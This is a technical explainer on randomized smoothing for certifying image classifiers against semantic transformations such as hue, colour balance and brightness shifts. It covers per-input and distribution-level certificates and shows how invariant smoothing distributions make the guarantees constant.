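# Choosing smoothing distributions for certified robustness to transformations, and when invariance makes the guarantee constant

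## How random transformations yield a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a machine-learning classifier keeps its answer when somebody alters the input. It labels many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, one can prove that no alteration below a certain size would change the result. Researchers first developed the method for small amounts of noise on the pixels of an image, but it also works for other changes, such as shifting the hue, blurring or rotating an image, or reordering the words of a text. For these changes, the strength of the guarantee depends on the distribution from which the random alterations are drawn. For some of them, a good choice of distribution gives a guarantee that stays the same however large the change becomes.

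Given an image that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually compute an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for a person to notice that makes the network return another label. Many defences consisted of training a network against known attacks, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certificate is a proof that a prediction, or an accuracy, survives every perturbation in a stated set, whatever method the attacker uses to find one.

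### Noise on pixels

The base classifier is the ordinary model that labels each altered copy. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most frequent label, and the alterations are drawn from a probability distribution called the smoothing distribution. In the original setting, the alteration is Gaussian noise, which means adding an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value of every pixel.

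Others had already proved guarantees for this construction, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every perturbed image within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of the area under the standard bell curve lies to the left of Φ⁻¹(p). The radius is a distance in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. The full theorem also uses the runner-up label's share, but *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) notes that in practice people assign the entire share that does not go to A to one other label,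 which gives the short formula.

For colour values between 0 and 1 and noise with σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 if 90% of the noisy copies get label A. It is 1.16 if 99% do, and zero if 50% do.

Certified accuracy is the usual measure for a whole test set. It is the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate that covers perturbations up to a given size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy, in this case from 67% to 44% between the two settings.

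### Why a small rotation falls outside

With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers only small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues calculate that it allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has 150,528 colour values. Raising every value by one grey level, which nobody would notice, produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. Brightening the picture by a tenth of the full range produces a norm of about 39. Certifying that much with pixel noise, even at a vote share of 99%, would require a σ near 17, which would leave no trace of the picture.

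Rotation has the same problem for a different reason. A turn of a degree or two moves every edge slightly, so some dark pixels along the edges become light and some light ones become dark. Nine colour values changing from one end of the scale to the other are enough to reach a radius of 3.0.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, call such changes semantic transformations because they preserve what the image shows, as when a car is turned by ten degrees. Random brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction cut one strong ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. But an attacker has few parameters to choose. A rotation can alter many pixels, but its angle alone determines it. A brightness change also has one parameter, and a colour balance change has a handful. A guarantee only has to cover those few dimensions, though testing every value can't provide one, because an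 angle can take infinitely many values.

The smoothed classifier therefore randomizes the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels. If φ(x, α) is the image x after a transformation with parameter α, the classifier draws random values of α from the smoothing distribution, computes φ(x, α) for each, and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. The brightness change that had size 39 in pixel space has size 0.1 in parameter space. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 on the brightness parameter and a vote share of 90%, the same formula as before gives a radius of 0.26, so the guarantee covers the change.

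### Transformations that combine

That step needs a justification because the formula for pixels relies on the fact that when an attacker adds a perturbation and the smoothing then adds noise, the total change is their sum. Transformations do not always combine this simply.

Some transformations have additive composability, which means that applying the transformation with parameter a and then with b is the same as applying it once with a + b, and parameter zero changes nothing. For example, turning a volume knob by 10 degrees and then by 20 is the same as turning it by 30.

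A property weaker than additivity is often enough. A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with a new parameter computed from the two old ones. (Li and colleagues also require the rule for the new parameter to be smooth and never map two parameters to the same one.) For example, suppose a shop takes 10 euros off a price and then 20% off the rest, and afterwards takes off another 8 euros and halves what remains. The result is the same as taking 20 euros off the original price and charging 40% of the rest. The discounts are not additive, because the single equivalent discount starts by taking off 20 euros rather than 10 + 8 = 18. Changing an image's brightness and then its contrast follows the same arithmetic, so it is also resolvable without being additive.

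Some sets of transformations also form a group, meaning that any two members combine into another member and every member has one that undoes it. The reorderings of a deck of cards form a group. Gaussian blurs do not, although they have additive composability, because further blurring cannot restore the sharp image. The orbit of an input is everything the group can turn it into, so the orbit of a deck is all the possible orders of its cards. A property is invariant if it stays the same within each orbit, as the number of aces does when the deck is reordered.

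A classifier is invariant if it returns the same label for every input in an orbit. A smoothing distribution is invariant if it produces the same distribution of transformed inputs from any starting point in the orbit, just as a perfect shuffle makes every order of the cards equally likely, whatever order the deck was in before. Some guarantees are constant because the smoothing distribution is invariant.

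### The certificate for one input

A per-input certificate guarantees that one input's predicted label does not change. Li and colleagues derive theirs for transformations by considering the worst base classifier consistent with the predictions observed on randomly transformed copies of the input.

For a fixed image x, the parameter values z for which the base classifier gives label A to φ(x, z) form a region in parameter space. Nobody knows the shape of this region for a large neural network. The vote reveals only the probability p that a parameter drawn from the smoothing distribution falls into it.

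An attacker transforms the image x with parameter α. The smoothed classifier receives φ(x, α), draws a random parameter ε, and passes φ(φ(x, α), ε) to the base classifier. If the transformation is resolvable, this equals φ(x, ε′), where ε′ is a new parameter computed from α and ε. The attack therefore changes only the distribution of the parameter applied to the original x, and for an additive transformation it shifts that distribution by α. The region for label A does not change. It had probability p under the old distribution, and the attack succeeds only if its probability under the new one is too low for A to win the vote.

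Let f₀ be the density of the old distribution and f₁ that of the new. To find the region with the lowest probability under the new distribution among all those with probability p under the old, sort the parameter values by the ratio f₁/f₀ and add them to the region, starting with the lowest ratio, until it has probability p under the old distribution. Call its probability under the new distribution ξ(p).

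This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The ratio of new to old probability is at most some threshold t inside the worst region and at least t outside it. Any other region with the same old probability replaces part of the worst region with an outside part of equal old probability. The part removed has at most t units of new probability per unit of old, and the part added has at least t, so the swap cannot lower the new probability.

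The same argument puts a ceiling on the other labels. If the runner-up had at most a share p_B of the votes, no other label can rise above 1 − ξ(1 − p_B) after the attack. Label A therefore still wins whenever

ξ(p) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1,

and with the usual choice p_B = 1 − p this comes down to ξ(p) > ½. The general form, for any two parameter distributions, is Li and colleagues' Theorem 1. Their Corollary 1 is the step that turns an attack with a resolvable transformation into such a pair of distributions.

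For Gaussian noise and an additive transformation with a single parameter, the ratio f₁/f₀ rises steadily in the direction of the attack. The worst region is then everything on the near side of some cut-off, and

ξ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |α|/σ).

In the brightness example, with σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, an attack of 0.1 leaves label A with at least 78% of the votes, while an attack of 0.3 could reduce its share to 41%. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at |α| = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues. In their pixel setting, the worst-case region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation, so the worst-case base classifier is linear.

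Suppose the noise is uniform on an interval of width w. Shifting the interval by α uncovers a strip at one end, which has probability |α|/w under the original distribution and zero under the new one. The worst region includes this whole strip. The two densities are equal on the rest of the original interval, so ξ(p) = p − |α|/w, and the certificate holds for |α| < w(p − ½).

When both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a vote share of 90% certifies brightness changes up to 0.28 with uniform noise and 0.26 with Gaussian noise. At 99%, the limits are 0.34 and 0.47. The uniform radius cannot exceed 0.35, half the width of the noise interval, whereas the Gaussian radius grows without limit as the vote share approaches 100%. Li and colleagues note that such comparisons assume the base classifier performs equally well under every noise distribution with the same variance. A real network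 may not, and then only an experiment can determine which noise is better.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest that vote shares alone can guarantee. For any perturbation beyond it, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes. Actual networks rarely match this worst case. When they attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a label-changing perturbation within one and a half times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice the radius for 53%.

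The method's practical weakness is that someone has to work out the ratio f₁/f₀ and the regions it defines. Yang and colleagues did this for a wide range of additive noises, in some cases only as a precomputed table of radii. For complicated random transformations, the calculation becomes intractable. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) study attackers who tamper with training data. They still describe Neyman–Pearson tests as the standard approach, but one that is feasible only for simple smoothing schemes. They replace the exact worst region with bounds on how far apart the two distributions are.

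### The certificate for a whole data distribution

One such measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) use total variation to certify a model's accuracy.

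A distributional certificate is a lower bound on accuracy over a whole data distribution whose inputs have shifted by a bounded average amount. It is meant for changes that nobody aims at a particular image. For example, pictures from a street camera turn bluer at dusk and paler in fog, some a lot and others hardly at all. Because the size of the change varies so much, a limit on the average suits these changes better than a limit on each picture.

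The distance between two images is the size of the smallest parameter that turns one into the other, and infinite if no parameter does. The distance between two data distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by matching the inputs of one distribution with those of the other. Matched inputs must have the same label. Kumar and colleagues prefer this measure because the alternatives fail when they are needed. For instance, total variation between the data distributions themselves jumps to its maximum of 1 as soon as the shifted images no longer overlap with the original ones. Older guarantees that used the Wasserstein distance needed a bound on how sharply the network's output can vary, and that bound is enormous for deep networks.

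The classifier in this scheme draws one random parameter, transforms the image, and returns the base classifier's label for the transformed image, without taking a vote. Its accuracy on an image is the probability, over the random draw, that this label is correct.

Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on the total variation between the smoothing distributions of two images at distance d. The function ψ must never decrease and must be concave, which means its slope never increases. Under these conditions, a shift of average size ε changes the accuracy by at most ψ(ε) (Kumar and colleagues, Theorem 1).

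Lemma 1 supplies the bound ψ for transformations:

1. Take two images at a finite distance d. By definition some parameter θ of size d turns the first into the second.
2. Smoothing the second image means applying θ to the first and then a random δ. By additive composability this is the same as applying θ + δ to the first image.
3. Both smoothing distributions therefore consist of transformed copies of one and the same image. The parameter is δ in one case and θ + δ in the other.
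4. Feeding two random quantities through the same function cannot make them easier to tell apart. So the total variation between the two sets of images is at most that between δ and θ + δ, which is a textbook calculation.

For Gaussian noise, ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, and for uniform noise of width w, ψ(d) = min(d/w, 1).

The theorem follows in three more steps. First, we pair the original inputs with the shifted ones so that the average distance is at most ε. Paired inputs share a label, because pairs with different labels are infinitely far apart and would make the average distance infinite. Second, we take one pair at distance d. Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can differ, including the event of a correct answer, so the probabilities of a correct answer on the two inputs differ by at most ψ(d). Third, we average over all pairs. The accuracy changes by at most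 the average of ψ(d). Because ψ is concave, that average is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

Because ψ is concave, the bound holds even if an adversary concentrates the perturbation on some of the images. With an average budget of ε, for example, the adversary might leave half of the images unchanged and shift the others by 2ε. The resulting loss is at most half of ψ(2ε), which by concavity never exceeds ψ(ε).

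With Gaussian noise of σ = 1 in the parameters and an average shift of 0.5, ψ is 0.197. So a model that is right 90% of the time on randomly transformed but unshifted images is still right at least 70% of the time after any such shift. If two images within reach of each other have identical smoothing distributions, ψ is zero and the accuracy does not fall.

### Two kinds of promise

A per-input certificate guarantees that one prediction stays the same under any transformation within its radius. The prediction may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the inputs whose predictions are both correct and stable.

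The same user learns nothing about a particular image from a distributional certificate. The 20-point drop in accuracy allowed in the example could fall entirely on a single class. Individual predictions are also random, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. However, the certificate covers shifts in which some inputs change far more than any per-input radius would allow, as long as the average change stays within the certified limit. The proof works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between the predicted and true regions of an image, so it doesn't require a classifier.

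However, because the definition allows infinite distances, a shift in hue combined with even the slightest change of another kind makes the average distance infinite, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What a guarantee costs

No formula gives a neural network's vote share p under random inputs, so one has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first drew 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to estimate its share. They then used a lower confidence limit in place of the estimate, so that the certificate was wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%.

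Certification needs many copies because high vote shares are hard to establish. If every copy gets label A, then at the same confidence level, 100 copies justify a radius of 1.5σ, 1,000 copies justify 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies justify 3.8σ, so using 1,000 times as many copies increases the radius by a factor of only about 2.5.

The procedure took 15 seconds on one graphics card for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. At 15 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours. Kumar and colleagues used the same type of 110-layer network and computed a certificate for the whole data distribution in about 25 seconds. They used 100,000 samples in total, the same number the first procedure used for each image. Afterwards, each prediction requires one pass through the network, as it would without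 a guarantee.

The base classifier usually has to train on randomly altered images as well as clean ones, because networks that have seen only clean images tend to fail on altered ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this training requirement and sampling as the two main obstacles to using the method. The theorem holds for any model, but an off-the-shelf model gets poor certificates.

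Sampling is still the bottleneck in 2026. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images in the standard way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Stopping once the estimate has settled, or giving easy images fewer samples, lowers the average but still leaves many passes per image. They instead train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. A one-time check on held-out images determines how much to subtract from its predictions to make them conservative. One pass replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of what sampling achieves. The preparation takes so much computation that the method saves time overall only after about 100,000 queries.

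*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a simpler method. Instead of computing the certificate, it tests whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold, which is tuned on a few hundred unlabelled images. The test takes one pass through the network and the label takes another 50, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing in the paper's set-up. On ImageNet, certified accuracy drops from 56% to 49% at a radius of 0.14 and from 48% to 28% at 0.5. At 0.75, the paper reports no certificates from the test. A cautious variant runs the full procedure whenever an image fails the test, which reduces the computational saving at radius 0.14 to a factor of 2.4.

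Both shortcuts also change the guarantee. In ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% risk of error comes from the sampling alone and applies to each image separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has flipped their label, and they note that the rate can be higher for particular classes. Park and colleagues' guarantee likewise holds with a chosen probability for a random future image. Kumar and colleagues went further, giving up guarantees for single inputs altogether, and their certificate needs only one pass per prediction. Both Zargarbashi's and Park's teams ran their image experiments with pixel noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues' argument applies to any smoothing scheme with known bounds, so it should carry over to noise on hue or brightness, but the savings there have yet to be measured.

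## Hue and colour balance: noise that makes the guarantee constant

The tint of a photograph depends on the lighting and the camera as well as on the objects in it. A network that has learned the usual colours of things can fail when the tint changes. Kumar and colleagues certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under a shift in hue, a shift in colour balance, and a joint change in brightness and saturation. For hue and for colour balance, they found smoothing distributions that make ψ, the bound on lost accuracy, zero for shifts of any size.

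### Separate noise levels for training and smoothing

Kumar and colleagues used a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, as the base classifier. They trained several copies, each on images with a different amount of random colour change. Each copy took a few hours to train on one graphics card. For colour balance, and for brightness and saturation, they certified the copies with smoothing distributions of several widths, but for hue they used only one distribution.

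The smoothing noise alone determines ψ. The training noise affects only the accuracy on randomly transformed but unshifted images, from which the certificate subtracts ψ. The proof holds for any combination of smoothing and training noise.

Kumar and colleagues estimate this accuracy from 100,000 samples and use the lower limit at 99.9% confidence, which is only 0.3 percentage points below the estimate when accuracy is about 88%. The published version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), states that the limit holds for the whole distribution of images, not just the samples. That would require independent samples, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so 100,000 samples must include many repeats. For images outside the test set, a margin of up to one percentage point is more realistic, and differences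 in certified accuracy smaller than that mean little.

The published version also adds a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a smaller, 20-layer network. The results follow similar trends.

### Turning the colour wheel

Image files usually store a pixel's colour as amounts of red, green and blue. HSV describes the same colour by hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the distance from grey, and value is the brightness.

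A hue shift by θ adds θ to the hue of every pixel, wrapping around to zero after a full turn. A shift of 120° turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. Greys stay as they are. Two shifts in a row add up, so hue shifts have additive composability. No shift is larger than 180°, because turning the colour wheel by 200° in one direction is the same as turning it by 160° in the other.

For smoothing, Kumar and colleagues draw one angle δ uniformly from −180° to 180° and turn the whole image by it. The guarantee is constant for the following reason:

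1. The base classifier receives the original image turned by δ. If someone has already shifted the image by θ, it receives the original turned by θ + δ.
2. Take any arc of the wheel, for example one 40° wide. The angle δ falls into it with probability 40/360, or one ninth.
3. The angle θ + δ falls into this arc exactly when δ falls into the same arc turned back by θ. The turned arc is also 40° wide, so the probability is again one ninth.
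4. This works for every arc, so δ and θ + δ have the same distribution on the wheel.
5. In both cases the base classifier therefore receives the same original image, turned by an angle from the same distribution. The total variation between the two sets of images is zero, and so is ψ.

Uniform noise on an interval loses the strip that a shift uncovers at one end, but a full circle has no ends.

One could also draw a separate angle for every pixel. The guarantee would then also cover shifts that turn different parts of the picture by different angles, but the classifier would have to recognize objects in images where every pixel has a random hue, whereas a single angle preserves the colour pattern.

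Kumar and colleagues trained a network on hue rotations from the full circle and got a certified accuracy of 87.9%, whatever the average hue shift. Networks trained on a narrower range, from −β to β, also had constant guarantees, but these were lower and mostly fell as β got smaller. The smoothing always draws from the whole circle, so these networks had to label images with hue rotations outside their training range.

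The network trained on random hues is about as accurate without smoothing as with it. When Kumar and colleagues shifted the hues of test images by random angles, its measured accuracy almost coincided with the certified line. But that test doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who searches for a hue that makes the network err on each image. Smoothing with a random hue shift makes such a search pointless, because the attacker's angle doesn't change the distribution of images that the network receives.

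The probability of a correct label is also the same before and after the shift for each image separately, so the guarantee does not depend on averaging over the dataset. If a smoothed classifier took a vote over many random hues, it would have a certificate for every possible hue shift on each input where one label wins clearly.

The proof depends on how the software changes the hue. Some programs rotate the red, green and blue values around the grey axis, the line on which all three are equal. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, built a network on this definition and noted that it moves some colours outside the valid range. For example, rotating full yellow, (1, 1, 0), by 60° gives (0.33, 1.33, 0.33), and the program has to cut 1.33 to 1, the maximum pixel value. Rotating back by 60° then gives (0.78, 0.78, 0.11), a duller yellow than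 the original.

With this definition, two shifts no longer combine exactly, which breaks the first step of the proof. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, measured the error by shifting the hue of images and then shifting it back. The average error exceeded 7% for every step size they tried except multiples of 120°, which only swap the three channels. When they instead shifted the hue angle directly, in a format closely related to HSV, the error was negligible.

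### What a random hue discards

After a uniform draw, the rotation angle can't be determined from the image, so the original hues are lost. Brightness, saturation and the differences in hue between pixels remain. A flag with yellow and blue stripes may become red and cyan, but the two colours are still opposite on the colour wheel.

How much this loss matters depends on the task. Lengyel and colleagues measured the accuracy of ordinary networks on test images at their original hue, and also their average accuracy over hue shifts all around the colour wheel. This average is roughly what a network would score with a hue shift drawn uniformly at random, and therefore what it could certify, apart from the confidence margin. They trained each network with and without colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training images.

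| Dataset | No jitter, original hue | No jitter, all hues | Jitter, original hue | Jitter, all hues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% | 55.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% | 13.4% | 68.8% | 68.4% |

On CIFAR-10, giving up the original hue lowers accuracy from 93.7% to 92.9%. The certified accuracy of Kumar and colleagues, 87.9%, is five points lower still. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in training, since Lengyel and colleagues trained a different version of the network for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 90.

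For cars, which come in any colour, random hues in training even help. The result for flowers is harder to interpret. Although many flowers have a characteristic colour, colour jitter raises the accuracy slightly, perhaps because the extra variety makes up for a small training set. AugMix, a training method that mixes several distorted copies of each image, reached 75.5% at the original hue but only 16.0% over all hues. Using hue may therefore add several points of accuracy here, though AugMix and colour jitter differ in more than their treatment of colour.

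In some tasks, hue is part of the answer. Lengyel and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue on a grey background. The task was to identify both the digit and its colour, 30 classes in all. An ordinary network reached 71.6% accuracy, while two networks designed to ignore colour reached 24.2% and 29.4%.

Smoothing with uniform hue noise could not do much better on this task. If the three versions of a digit differ only in hue, they have the same smoothing distribution, so the classifier returns "red seven" with the same probability for a red, a green and a blue seven. The probabilities of the three possible answers add up to at most one, so the average accuracy over the three versions is at most one third. The guarantee would still be constant, at 33% or less, but the theorem covers only shifts that preserve the label, and here a hue shift changes it.

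In a second experiment, Lengyel and colleagues gave each of the ten digits a typical hue and varied how much individual images deviated from it. A network that ignored hue outperformed their best hue-sensitive one once the standard deviation reached 48°. The typical hues were 36° apart, so at that point the colours of digits with neighbouring hues overlapped heavily.

A robot experiment shows that training on random hues can remove more colour information than robustness requires. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. To protect it against coloured spotlights, they varied the hue of the training images by up to 180° either way, along with their saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The arm then had to pick up a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed.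 Under normal light it succeeded in 48.8% of 80 trials, compared with 78.8% when the model was trained without the added variation. In about nine in ten failures the arm grasped the wrong ball, so it chose wrongly nearly as often as it succeeded, as if the model were guessing.

The model seems to have stopped using colour at all. On one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 90.5% of the time with grey images and 89.8% with coloured ones. In principle, it could still have identified the red ball by the direction from one ball's hue to the other's, because rotating the colour wheel preserves the order of the colours around it. When Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only the other properties, the real arm picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

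### Noise on part of the circle

If hue carries information, one might want to draw δ from only part of the circle, so that the most unnatural colours never appear. A short calculation shows the drawback.

Let δ be uniform between −β and β, with β at least 90°. The random angles fill an arc of length 2β and leave a gap of 360° − 2β on the opposite side of the wheel. A hue shift of θ turns the arc by θ, so that its leading end moves into the old gap. The total variation is the share of the turned arc that lies there. At first this share grows with θ, but once θ exceeds the width of the gap, the turned arc already covers all of it and there is nothing more to gain. The total variation is therefore

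min(θ, 360° − 2β) / (2β).

With β = 150°, the arc is 300° long and the gap is 60° wide. A 30° shift lowers accuracy by at most 30/300, or 10 percentage points. A 60° shift lowers it by at most 20 points, and the limit stays at 20 for larger shifts because the far end of the shifted arc wraps around to hues that the original arc already covered. For uniform noise of the same width on a straight line, the limit would be 60 points at a shift of 180°.

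The expression rises linearly with θ and then stays constant, so it is concave and can serve as ψ. It therefore also bounds the loss for average shifts. Its largest value is 180°/β − 1.

| β | Shift at which the bound stops growing | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 180° | 100 points |
| 120° | 120° | 50 points |
| 150° | 60° | 20 points |
| 165° | 30° | 9.1 points |
| 175° | 10° | 2.9 points |
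| 179° | 2° | 0.6 points |
| 180° | none | 0 points |

The guarantee thus approaches the constant one gradually as the gap closes. If β is below 90°, the arc covers less than half the circle, so a shift of 2β moves it entirely onto new hues. The bound then reaches 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

For CIFAR-10, a partial arc is hardly ever worth using. With β = 150°, even a perfect base classifier could not guarantee more than 80% for average shifts of 60° or more, which is less than the 87.9% that Kumar and colleagues certified with the full circle. For small shifts, the partial arc could do better only if it improved accuracy on unshifted images. Lengyel and colleagues' figures suggest that knowing the original hue adds about 0.8 points of accuracy on this dataset. Any partial arc loses at least 0.28 points per degree until its bound levels off, which cancels that gain before the average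 shift reaches three degrees. On a dataset where knowing the hue added 20 points, β = 150° would be worth serious consideration.

### Colour balance

A shift in colour balance makes one colour channel stronger or weaker relative to the others, as evening light strengthens the red in a scene. Kumar and colleagues describe the shift by three numbers, θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B). They multiply all red values by 2^θ_R, green values by 2^θ_G and blue values by 2^θ_B, then divide every value by the largest one in the scaled image, so that the maximum is always 1.

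Suppose the channels peak at 1.0 for red, 0.8 for green and 0.5 for blue. The shift (−1, 0, 1) halves the red and doubles the blue, which gives peaks of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The largest value is already 1, so the division changes nothing. The shift (1, 0, 0) raises the red peak to 2, and the division then gives peaks of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.25.

These shifts compose additively despite the division. Each division scales the three channels by the same number, and the next division cancels any common factor. So only the product of the powers of two remains, and their exponents add.

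For the same reason, adding the same number to all three exponents has no effect. The size of a shift is the length of the shortest vector θ that produces it. Doubling the red has size 0.82 rather than 1, because (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) has the same effect as (1, 0, 0). A shift of size 1 can change the ratio of red to green by a factor of up to 2.7.

The obvious smoothing distribution adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each exponent. The same Gaussian bound as before then limits the loss. Kumar and colleagues write it as

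ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the normal distribution function. For σ = 10 and ε = 1, its argument is 1/28.3, or 0.035. Near zero, erf is about 1.13 times its argument, so the loss is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With σ = 0.8, the same shift could cost 47 points.

Noise with σ = 10 is extreme because a draw one standard deviation above the mean multiplies a channel by 1,024. Kumar and colleagues used this smoothing noise, with training noise of only 0.8, when they compared their certified accuracy with the accuracy an undefended network achieved under random colour shifts. The certified accuracy was often higher.

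If an image's three channels have the same peak, the random scaling makes one of them the strongest, and the division then sets that channel's peak to 1. If the second-strongest channel's exponent is lower by g, that channel peaks at 2^−g. When g is 8, this peak is 1/256, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file, so the second and third channels are black.

The gap grows in proportion to σ. For three independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest exceeds the second-largest by 0.85 on average, so at σ = 10 the average gap is 8.5. The table gives the resulting share of pictures with only one visible channel, together with the largest loss for an average shift of size 1.

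| σ | Largest loss at ε = 1 | Pictures with one visible channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 47 points | practically none |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 44% |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 points | 99% |

As σ increases, one channel almost always dominates. Any initial difference between the channels' peaks becomes negligible next to the noise, so each channel dominates about a third of the time. An attacker's colour shift can change which channel dominates only when the two strongest are almost tied. Wide noise makes such ties rare, so the loss disappears.

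### One channel at random

One can replace the Gaussian with its limit as the width grows. Kumar and colleagues pick one of the three channels with equal probability, scale it so that its peak is 1, and set the other two to zero.

A colour shift has no effect on the result, because it multiplies each channel by a constant, and dividing the channel by its own peak removes that constant. In the earlier example, the shift (−1, 0, 1) lowered the red channel's peak from 1.0 to 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 restores the original channel. With or without the shift, the base classifier therefore receives one of the same three pictures, each with probability one third, so ψ is zero again.

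The certified accuracy is 87.1% for every average shift. The guarantee from Gaussian noise with σ = 10 falls below this once the average shift exceeds about 3.2, even with a perfect base classifier.

For this test, Kumar and colleagues used networks trained with Gaussian colour noise, and σ = 0.8 gave the best result, 87.1%. At that noise level, a training image with equal channel peaks almost never looks like a single channel. The second-strongest channel falls below an eighth of the strongest in only about one draw in a thousand. The network was therefore tested on a kind of image that was almost absent from its training, and training on single channels directly might well raise the figure.

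Each draw discards two of the three channels, and with them nearly all information about colour. The remaining image is in shades of one colour. Some shapes can also disappear. For example, the white letters on a red stop sign stand out in the green and blue channels, where the sign is dark, but almost vanish in the red channel, where sign and letters are both bright. The classifier of Kumar and colleagues labels a single draw, so it has to rely on whichever channel that draw keeps.

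Colour doesn't contribute much to accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette trained the same type of network on coloured and on grey images and measured error rates of 7.9% and 8.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. But a greyscale image mixes all three channels, so it retains some contrasts that a single channel lacks.

Random selection also discards more information than this guarantee requires. A colour shift can change only the relative strengths of the three channels, and scaling each channel to a peak of 1 while keeping them all would remove only that information. The result would be equally unaffected by colour shifts, without any random draw, and the letters on the stop sign would remain legible.

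## Brightness, saturation and contrast: uniform and Gaussian noise compared

Unlike a hue rotated around the colour wheel, brightness never returns to its starting point as it increases. We therefore cannot spread noise evenly over all possible brightness changes, and the guarantee weakens as the change grows, at a rate that depends on the smoothing distribution.

### Lifting brightness and saturation

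Kumar and colleagues change brightness and saturation in the HSV format, where both lie between 0 and 1. The nonnegative parameters θ_V and θ_S set the changes in brightness and saturation, respectively. They add (2^θ_V − 1) times the image's mean brightness to every pixel's brightness, which multiplies the mean by 2^θ_V. They raise saturation in the same way, using θ_S. Finally, they divide all the brightness and saturation values by the largest among them, so that none exceeds 1.

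Suppose a picture's brightness runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.4. With θ_V = 1 and θ_S = 0, every pixel gains 0.4, so the range becomes 0.4 to 1.4, and dividing by 1.4 rescales it to 0.29 to 1. Black becomes dark grey and the picture looks washed out. The colours also get paler because the division applies to the saturation too.

Two such lifts in a row are equivalent to one lift with parameter θ₁ + θ₂. The first adds 2^θ₁ − 1 times the original mean, making the mean 2^θ₁ times as large. The second then adds 2^θ₁(2^θ₂ − 1) times the original mean, for a total of 2^(θ₁+θ₂) − 1 times. The divisions cancel as they did for colour balance.

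A negative parameter would lower every pixel by the same amount and could push the darkest ones below zero, so Kumar and colleagues prove additivity only for parameters of zero or more. Their certificate covers pictures that become washed out but not darker. They also can't use Gaussian smoothing noise, because half of the draws would be negative, so they draw both parameters independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and a.

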